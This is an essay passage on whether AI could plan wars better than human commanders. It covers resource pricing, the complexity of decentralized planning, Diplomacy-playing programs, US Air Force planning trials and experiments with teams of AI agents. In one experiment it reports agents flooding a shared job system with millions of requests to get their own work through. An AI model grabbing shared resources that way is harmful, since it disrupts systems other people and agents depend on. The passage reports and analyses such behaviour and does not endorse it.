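With one kind of reserve, dynamic programming takes so little compute that planners need no better method. But armies share many resources, such as divisions, horses, shells, bridges and boats. With ten units of each of six resources, the planner has to try 66⁶ splits, or about 83 billion, for each front it adds. It helps to give each resource a shadow price instead of trying every split.

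The price is a threshold for how much a unit of the resource has to achieve. Headquarters announces it, and each front asks for every unit that would gain it more than the price. If the fronts together ask for too many, headquarters raises the price, and if they ask for too few, it lowers it. All the fronts can work out their replies at the same time. Here is what each further division would gain on five fronts, in arbitrary units:

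| Front | First division | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

At a price of 10, the fronts' total demand is six divisions, so four would stand idle. At a price of 4 it is twelve, two too many. At 6 it is ten: three each for A and B, two for C, and one each for D and E. No other allocation of the reserve does better, because moving a division would give up a gain of more than 6 for one of 6 or less. Headquarters needed three rounds of messages and never saw the table. Groves and Radner reached a similar result about announced prices in a particular model of a team.

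An AI strategist can do nearly all the thinking for its fronts in parallel, and only the price changes happen in sequence.

Pricing works here because each further division gains less than the one before, and it can fail when that isn't true. Suppose front A needs six divisions to break through, which is worth 60, and gains nothing from fewer. Front B also needs six, and its breakthrough is worth 66. Front C gains 4 from each of up to four divisions. With ten divisions, the best plan gives six to B and four to C, for a total of 82. But at a price below 4, the fronts ask for 16 divisions. Between 4 and 10 they ask for 12, and between 10 and 11 only B asks, for six. No price makes them ask for ten. If headquarters settles on a price of 10.5, four divisions stand idle and the total is 66. Attacks often have thresholds like this, so a commander who relied on prices alone would sometimes scatter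 his reserve or leave part of it unused. Dynamic programming finds the best plan here because it makes no assumption about how the gains rise, but it is practical only with a few kinds of resource.

Prices also miss effects that do not involve a shared resource. Oudinot's retreat used nothing that Macdonald wanted, but it still put Macdonald in danger. Headquarters could charge Oudinot for retreating, but to set the charge it would have to work out how badly the retreat would hurt Macdonald, and that requires the joint planning that the prices were meant to avoid.

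### When each front knows something different

The analysis so far has assumed one strategist who knows everything relevant and only has to choose. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with their size, describes what happens when that knowledge is divided.

The complexity class *P* contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size, and theorists count these as tractable. Problems in *PSPACE* need an amount of memory limited in the same way, but may take exponential time. Problems in *NEXP* have solutions that a computer can check in exponential time, though finding one may take much longer. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

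*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) studies agents that share one goal but each see only part of the situation. Finding the best plan for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) adds messages between agents to the model and shows how much communication helps.

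| Who knows what | Finding the best joint plan |
|---|---|
| Every agent sees the whole situation | P-complete |
| One planner with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents with separate information, whose messages are costly or impossible | NEXP-complete |
| Several agents with free messages, whose pooled reports leave something hidden | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents with free messages, whose pooled reports reveal everything | P-complete |

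Joint planning is hard when agents have separate knowledge because each agent needs its own rulebook. Suppose five copies fight for four rounds, and before each round every copy gets one of two possible reports from its own front. Over the four rounds, a copy could face any of 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 situations, and its rulebook must name one of ten actions for each. There are therefore 10³⁰ possible rulebooks per copy and 10¹⁵⁰ sets of five. The best entry in the Berlin copy's rulebook depends on what the Silesian copy will do, which depends on reports the Berlin copy has not seen. Changing one entry can change the best choice for every other entry.

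A single planner who gets all five reports faces 32 combinations of reports and 100,000 joint plans each round, which makes about 10²⁶ branches over four rounds, still far too many to search one by one. But the planner can choose the best plan for each set of reports separately, because that choice doesn't depend on what it would have done after different reports.

Bernstein and colleagues proved their result with a tiling puzzle. Each of two agents sees one square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it, without knowing which square the other has. Their tiles must match if the squares are the same and fit together if the squares are neighbours. The agents are certain to succeed only if their rulebooks describe one consistent tiling of the entire grid, so whoever writes the rulebooks has to solve the whole puzzle.

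The pessimists can claim a real advantage for the AI here. Napoleon and his marshals were separate agents who could exchange only limited messages, which puts their problem in the NEXP row. Threads that share everything in one building can communicate almost freely, which moves the problem to the PSPACE row, where one planner decides. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* proves that when communication is free, no policy does better than having every agent report all it sees. Human staffs could never do this because people had to read all the reports.

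The advantage has limits, because a PSPACE-complete problem is still hard, and even the P-complete cases are easy only relative to the size of the written-out problem, which includes all 100,000 joint plans. Messages from the fronts also take resources, and Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied.

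Copies that lose contact can still follow a plan that one mind made beforehand. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact way to replace agents that share part of their information with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only what they all know, and gives each agent a rule for choosing an action based on its private reports. But this greatly increases the number of choices. If five copies have ten actions each and each private report can take two values, there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible rules per copy, so the coordinator has 10¹⁰ joint choices in each round instead of 10⁵.

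All these results concern the worst-case difficulty of finding the best plan, so they do not show that any particular war is hard to plan well. Goldman and Zilberstein describe useful classes of problem that a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time, in which largely independent agents work towards set goals.

### What survives the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some claims about the difficulty of planning rested on an assumption that is now known to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that gives a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. ETH held that any method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a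 method whose running time grows as 2 to the power (n × log log n)/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

The NEXP result does not depend on ETH. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time method can solve the planning problem for several agents with separate information. The single planner's problem is also PSPACE-complete whether or not ETH holds, because completeness only compares it with other problems in PSPACE. Calling that problem hard does assume that PSPACE is larger than P, which nobody has proved, but this assumption does not depend on ETH either.

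The refutation matters more for fully coupled fronts. Each plan on each front can be drawn as a dot, with a line joining any two compatible plans. A workable joint plan for k fronts is then a *clique*, a set of k dots all joined to one another. ETH implied that no method could find a clique of size k among n dots in time n raised to a power that grows more slowly than k. This meant that no method could do much better than trying every combination. The refutation removes the support for this claim, although Fortnow points out that it may still be true.

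The weaker claim that no method solves the problem in polynomial time for every number of fronts still holds, provided that P ≠ NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow wrote in November that P versus NP was still open. Marx (2022) describes in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction* how theorists use both assumptions, and others like them, to show that known methods are close to the best possible. Readers therefore have to check which assumption each result uses. One result that relies on the stronger version of ETH concerns searching a long list for a pair of items that fit together in a certain way. Theorists had believed that this takes about as long as comparing every pair, as a headquarters would if it compared all 523,776 pairs of its reports.

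The new method probably makes no practical difference to a strategist for now. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks by less than a tenth between a thousand variables and a million, and Fortnow expects that no version of the method will ever beat the programs people already use for such puzzles. The method also gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through many towns. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, under which 3-SAT would still need time of 2 to the power nᶜ for some c between 0 and 1.

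Gasarch also reports that Anthropic found a faster way to compute the shortest route between every pair of n towns, in about n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. For a thousand towns, that saves about a third of one per cent of the steps. Refuting a belief about the limits of computing can be a great discovery, but this speedup would barely change a headquarters' work.

### Planning better than the enemy

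The pessimists reply that a strategist needs only a better plan than its opponent's, not the best possible one. They argue that Napoleon won many battles without computing optimal plans, and that the enemy faces the same rapid growth in combinations with a slower mind.

Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, is a good test of this reply. Seven players each give an order to each of their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. Many orders are useful only in combination. For example, an army in Marseilles can support an attack from Paris on Burgundy, but the support order does nothing unless the army in Paris makes that attack.

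*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) reports that the seven players together have 10²²·³ possible combinations of orders on the first turn, when there are 22 units with about ten legal orders each. The median for turns with movement is 10⁴⁵·⁸, and the largest number in its sample of human games was 10⁶⁴·³, though many combinations lead to the same position. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), one player may control up to 17 units with an average of 26 orders each, which makes about 10²⁴ joint plans for a single turn.

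Researchers at Meta built Diplodocus, a program for the version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament between two versions of the program and 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and none of the players knew who the others were. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and came first and third in a rating that accounted for opponents' strength.

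Because there are so many joint plans, Diplodocus and DORA, the earlier program it builds on, ignore almost all of them. One neural network proposes a few plausible plans for each player. The program then plays these plans against one another many times, moving towards those that do well against what the other players are choosing. A second network evaluates the positions that would follow one turn later. The search therefore looks only one turn ahead and relies on what the networks learned in training for anything beyond that.

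DORA learned by playing against copies of itself. It was better than any human at a two-player version of the game, but did poorly in the full seven-player game unless the other players were copies of it. Such practice leads to play that no opponent can exploit in a game of pure conflict between two sides, but it can lead to habits that no human shares when there are seven players who sometimes need each other. Diplodocus therefore also learned from human games, and its calculations included a penalty for straying too far from what people do.

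Diplodocus still surprised experienced players. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), one of them, Zijlstra, recalled a game in which it played Italy and moved into one of Austria's home territories early on. Players would usually treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus ended the game in an extremely strong position.

Language models can also divide the work by choosing each unit's order in turn, taking into account the orders already chosen, as in *DipLLM* (2025). A player with 17 units then makes 17 choices from about 26 options each, or 442 options in all, instead of one choice from 10²⁴. The model averaged 23% of the score against a set of other programs, where an equal share among seven players would be 14%. General chat models did less well. In tests for *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which included the full game with negotiation, larger models scored higher, but the models, now more than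 a year old, made errors in 6 to 14% of cases.

The board game Diplomacy supports the pessimists on the difficulty of joint planning, since it has far more combinations of moves than any computer could search. Trained judgement about which plans to consider was still enough to beat most people. The game tests little else about command, because every player sees the whole board and all orders arrive on time.

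A cleverer enemy also reduces the advantage. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) generated simple military plans for 50 invented scenarios and let the opposing side choose from a growing number of replies. The first side won a simplified war game 92% of the time when its opponent considered one reply, and 82% when it considered eight. The plans came from random sampling, not a capable AI, so only the direction of the effect means much. An AI strategist that could outplan Schwarzenberg might not outplan him if he had a similar AI.

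### The US Air Force's trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and officers draw up candidate plans. In the second experiment, they had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all the AI plans would have worked. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as the people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

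That is about 300 solutions per problem. A commander who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to look through them, longer than the human staff took to write their three. By Simon's test, such a tool saves attention only if it can also discard most of its plans.

The third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, compared quality as well as speed. The problems included long-range strikes, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports the Air Force's figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically sound. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

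The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the people under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the people, unlike the software, forgot parts of them. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the data into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and the Air Force counts generating courses of action as only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. Henley adds that people had to simulate the weather by hand.

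The Air Force continued the experiments in 2026, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reports faster decisions. The 2025 results are strong evidence that software can write sound plans for separate tactical problems much faster than stressed officers can. They are weaker evidence about joint planning, because the published figures count how many plans were sound individually and don't measure whether a whole set could be carried out together.

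Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a planning tool based on GPT-4o to plan a campaign in the Pacific. The plan looked convincing but ignored the resource limits that tie the parts of such a campaign together. The team noticed this half an hour into the game, and one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

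This is one game with a model from 2024, and checking a plan against a list of available forces is easy to automate. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that such models cannot handle problems with no precedent in their training data. That is hard to believe after the refutation of ETH, in which a model found a method that specialists had missed for 27 years.

### Does extra intelligence help with long-range strategy?

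In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people at many tasks, but doubt that this will make it a much better strategist. They argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans, and compare planning to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a large computer simulation is much better than a rule of thumb, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until the simulation does no better than the seasonal average. War and business involve many people who are hard to predict, so they should also become unpredictable after a while. A strategy made of many moves and countermoves would then be of little use, however carefully it was planned.

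On army entrance tests taken by Swedish men, heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors about 0.6, and doctors 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue from these scores that processing information quickly is not the key to leadership, because if it were, leaders should come from the top thousandth of the population.

They conclude that the relevant contest is between an AI with its own long-range plans and people who use AI to help with short-range tasks. As an example, they compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage.

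The campaign of 1813 gives their argument some support. The plan that beat Napoleon did not require deep calculation. The allied armies were to retreat from him and attack the forces he left behind. If Leggiere is right, Napoleon's worst long-range decision was the march on Berlin, even though he had weeks to think about it.

The Swedish scores are less convincing. They reflect whom people choose as leaders, which also depends on ambition, connections and charm, so they are little evidence of how much a leader gains from being cleverer. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would already hire cleverer ones if it helped. Even so, the scores cover only the range of human ability, and an AI could be far outside it.

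Two readers objected in comments below the essay. One pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. The other rejected their division of work into short-range and long-range. Barak and Edelman count a scientific paper as short-range because others can judge it as soon as it is finished. The commenter noted that scientists also pursue programmes over many years, such as Richard Hamilton's, which Grigori Perelman completed to prove the Poincaré conjecture, while many chief executives look no further than the next quarter. This disagreement affects how much AI's recent proofs count against the essay, because if a proof is a short-range product, Barak and Edelman would have expected machines to excel at it.

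A strategist can also revise its plans as a campaign unfolds, so a small advantage at short range can add up to a large one. If a strategist wins 55% of its engagements, and a campaign goes to whoever wins most of 61 equal and independent engagements, it would win the campaign about 78% of the time without ever looking beyond the next engagement. Most of the decisions that went wrong in August 1813, such as where to send Ney's corps, had consequences within a few days, which is about the range at which Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help.

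Replanning helps only a strategist who is ready to change its mind. Napoleon knew after Grossbeeren that the first march on Berlin had failed, but he still sent Ney to try again less than two weeks later.

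## What teams of AI agents achieve when work is divided

Researchers have begun to measure how much better several AI workers perform than one. Most test *agents*, which are language models that work in steps. An agent runs a program, searches the web or edits a file, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Agents that run the same model are copies, so these experiments test the design that would put a copy of the AI strategist beside every marshal.

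Compared with a single agent on the same budget, teams of AI agents have solved anywhere from 81% more problems to 70% fewer, depending mostly on the kind of task.

### One agent or several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The members of each team shared a total budget equal to a single agent's, on average about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, or several pages of text.

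The agents in an *independent* team worked separately, and a program combined their answers without comparing them. A *centralised* team had an orchestrator, an agent that divided the task, collected the results and checked them. In a *decentralised* team the agents debated one another, and a *hybrid* team had both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The table gives a single agent's success rate on four of the six tests, and how much higher or lower each team's rate was in relative terms.

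| Test | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

The financial questions divide well. A single agent worked through sources one at a time and covered too few of them. In a centralised team, different agents examined the news, the official filings and the effects on a company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

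In the planning test, set in the building game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. An agent working alone made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and making the wall. A team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everybody could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for reasoning.

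Averaged over all tests and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied so widely that this average means little. Teams tended to do worse than single agents when one agent alone already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. This pattern held up better under stricter statistical checks than any other in the study.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, while single agents failed 53%. Once the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no statistically significant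 effect on success. Checking the agents' work probably helps, but the 17-fold figure is weak evidence of how much.

The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all more than a year old. The budgets were tiny by current standards, and two of the tests used only 20 tasks per combination. The contrast between finance and planning should hold despite these limits because it comes from how the tasks are built, but the exact percentages probably won't.

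*Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, used newer models and let the teams spend more than the single agents. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 built 50 web applications from written specifications, each working both as a single agent and as a team in which a lead agent could hand parts of the work to up to five others at once. Other agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and the score is the share of tests passed.

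| Model and reasoning effort | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 minutes | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 minutes |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 minutes | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 minutes | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 minutes | 93.2%, $122, 174 minutes |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much per application as a single agent. The only statistically significant gain in score was 7.3 points, for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. Letting the single Sol agent think harder raised its score by 11.4 points but took three times as long. A commander with twelve minutes to decide would do better with the team, while one with forty minutes could rely on a single agent.

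Most of the extra cost came from reading, because each agent kept its own copy of the specification and its work so far and reread both at every step. At maximum effort, Opus's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Opus's lead also tended to decide how the parts would fit together before sending out helpers in successive waves, so its teams took longer than a single agent. Vals AI ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

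### Searching for what a test can recognise

Teams do better when they are looking for something that is easy to recognise once found. Anthropic ran one such search for *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which 45 agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had independent agents search assigned sections of the code.

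The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, both approaches used about the same number of tokens per flaw, so most of the team's advantage seems to have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. The team's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

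Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found a larger benefit from communication itself. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has six to ten levels. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same limit on actions. Teams had no leader, and each member had to claim a different approach. Members recorded their results, failures and scores in shared files. A group succeeded at a game if any member finished every level, whether or not its members could communicate.

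Teams of three finished 4.6% of games, about as many as 13 independent agents did. Teams of five finished 8.0%, about as many as 33 independent agents, so a team matched roughly four to seven times its own number. The effect was very uneven, with all of the fully solved games among four of the 25. In one of these four, teams of five succeeded 65% of the time, while all 64 single-agent attempts failed.

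Suppose a game has three levels, for which agent A would need one, six and two hours, and agent B five, one and four. Alone, A finishes in nine hours and B in ten. If each tells the other how to pass a level as soon as it has done so, they finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours, because the faster agent sets the pace on every level. In general, if agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ for stage j,

time without communication = minᵢ (Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ)

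time with communication = Σⱼ (minᵢ Xᵢⱼ),

and the second is never larger than the first. This assumes that a discovery passes between agents at no cost and that everybody can tell it is a real improvement. Park and colleagues call the mechanism "verified progress sharing".

The gain vanished when these assumptions failed. In two of the games, the researchers cut each agent's actions to a fifth, so that a team of five had the same total number of actions as a single agent. The team did worse than the single agent. Independent agents were also ahead of the team until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, because a team has to coordinate before it has much to share.

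The third case was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs in which agents often can't tell how close they are to a correct result. Pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the jobs, and independent pairs, which succeeded if either agent did, solved 62.4%. With only two runs of the communicating pairs and four of the single agents, the two rates are effectively equal.

Teams also did well on longer work when agents could measure progress. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, while keeping its accuracy at or above 99.4%. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human version and 3,160 for the best of four agents working independently. Near the end, one agent took the lead by combining its own design, which had fallen behind, with another agent's better scoring method.

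However, better models can make such teams unnecessary. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3. They used a weaker model on that benchmark so that the effect of communication would remain visible.

### How large a team should be

Sharing also makes agents more alike. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks with an automatic scorer, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and translating mathematics into a form that a computer can check. They divided 100 agents into teams of different sizes and kept the best result from any team. On all four tasks where they also ran a single team of 100, ten teams of ten beat it by 8 to 30%. On each of these tasks, a single team scored worse with 100 agents than with 64. Wang and colleagues explain that agents copy a teammate's good solution,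 which helps a small team but pulls a large one towards a single idea.

A formula shows why several small teams do well. If one attempt scores μ on average, with standard deviation σ, and scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N attempts scores about

μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

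On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best score is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with the number of attempts. The best of 100 agents should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it has no other attempts to choose from. The formula predicted a 13% advantage for the teams of ten on this task, and the measured advantage was 17%. The formula predicted the correct winner on nine of the study's twelve tasks, and it was least accurate where many attempts failed outright or hit a maximum score.

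Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager assigned all the work and collected the reports, and the other agents could not talk to each other. On the three tasks they report, these teams did worse than teams without a manager and even worse than independent agents. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it, so a single mind was again the bottleneck.

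In the financial analysis that Kim and colleagues tested, by contrast, a central orchestrator did best. A likely reason is that the financial questions had obvious parts to delegate, while the scored tasks called for experiments whose value nobody could judge in advance. The scored tasks also ran for 12 hours, so the agents had far more information to pass on.

### Parts that have to fit together

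The security flaws in Anthropic's search were largely unrelated, so an agent that missed one did not hinder the others. To test work whose parts depend more on one another, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents write an open-world fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were poor and had confusing interfaces, which Anthropic attributes to the models' lack of taste.

In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but only a small fraction became part of the game because the changes often conflicted. Groups running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files, so they hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. It made little difference whether the instructions prescribed teams, named a chief executive or left the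 agents to organise themselves.

Marshals who each stay in their own valley do not get in each other's way, but they cannot combine against one enemy army.

Anthropic achieved much more with a mathematical proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. *Formalising* a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. Agents at Anthropic formalised the theorem twice in 2026, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares the two projects.

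| | Published in September | Published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens, with a researcher directing | 1,000: one lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics | General-purpose database and code repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | One third as many |
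| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One seventh as long |

In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. The Prove2Me platform solved this. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory that the platform's designers work with, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could ask which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents did not edit the same text. In all, the agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

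The team of 1,000 worked without the platform. It received a list of 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones, with a one-sentence sketch of the route. The lead split the work and assigned it to the helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The database did much to keep the team consistent, because it can take writes from many agents at once without mixing them up. Each agent also looks up only what it needs, whereas thousands of agents' notes would overwhelm any single reader.

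Lean also let an agent use a colleague's theorem without studying its proof, because the computer had already checked it. A theorem's statement might take one line and its proof hundreds, so this saved a great deal of reading.

The time fell by a factor of about nine, from 264 hours to 28.7. The speedup can't be credited to the number of agents alone, because the second team also had a newer model, 47 lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones) that the first project had already proved, and a ready-made list of milestones.

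The token counts help separate these effects. The first project produced about 23 million output tokens an hour and the second about 70 million, so the team of 1,000 wrote only about three times as fast as a team of dozens. The other factor of three came from needing fewer tokens. Part of the threefold gain in writing speed may come from a faster model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) puts the new model's output speed at up to 30% above its predecessor's. Output token counts also exclude the time agents spend reading and waiting for Lean.

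A clean estimate would need the same model to start from the same material with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Anthropic's comparison still shows that a thousand agents can finish a piece of work with interdependent parts without a person directing them. Martin reports that the agents could not all share one machine, because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out in more than half of the runs with 100 agents, so each of the 1,000 had its own.

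Software can offer a similar test. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux operating system. Building something as large as Linux with a badly broken compiler is very hard, so the agents always had a demanding test of their work.

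### Scattered facts, identical choices and a lying scout

A commander often has to combine facts that no test can confirm in time. Anthropic studied this with groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. The group discussed the options and then voted.

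Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the agents based their choices on what they all already knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the TeamGym experiments, performance also dropped when researchers split the facts of a case among several agents.

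The strongest model lost much less than the others, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. But it still lost about 15 points on a problem small enough to fit in one agent's working memory. This supports the single-reader design when the reports also fit.

Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents came online together to build a game, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, and they all flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through, sometimes 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Copies commanding several corps might likewise crowd onto the best road. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, and a shared forum where they can agree on rules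 may help.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar by comparing them, but Anthropic did not tell the agent that anyone might be lying. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Of these experiments, this one most resembles war, though an enemy, unlike the scripted scout, would change its lies once they stopped working.

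### How far war resembles these tasks

The most successful teams worked on tasks with parts that agents could finish separately. They had a program or a judge to tell good results from bad ones, nobody was trying to defeat them, and a failed attempt wasted only some computing. Some headquarters work is like this, but some is very different.

| Work in a headquarters | Can threads divide it? | What can check the result before troops act? |
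|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictory orders | Yes, one pair of orders at a time | Comparing the orders |
| Timetables for marches | Mostly, one road at a time | Arithmetic on distances and road space |
| Estimating the enemy's strength | Partly, one front at a time | Other reports, some of which may be false |
| Predicting what the enemy will do | Partly, by trying different guesses | Nothing reliable |
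| Choosing where the last reserve goes | The analysis, but not the choice | A simulation at best |

The upper rows cover real failures. A thread that compared orders would have flagged the two that Murat received in 1806, and in 1813 it would have flagged that Napoleon and Macdonald were both counting on Ney's corps. The experiments give good reason to expect AI teams to do this kind of work very well. The Air Force's trials also support this, since their software wrote sound plans for separate tactical problems within a minute.

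In the lower rows of the table, the commander gets one attempt. Wang and colleagues could run 100 agents on a task and discard 99 of the results, but Ney could fight Dennewitz only once. He could have compared plans beforehand, but only if he had a way to score them.

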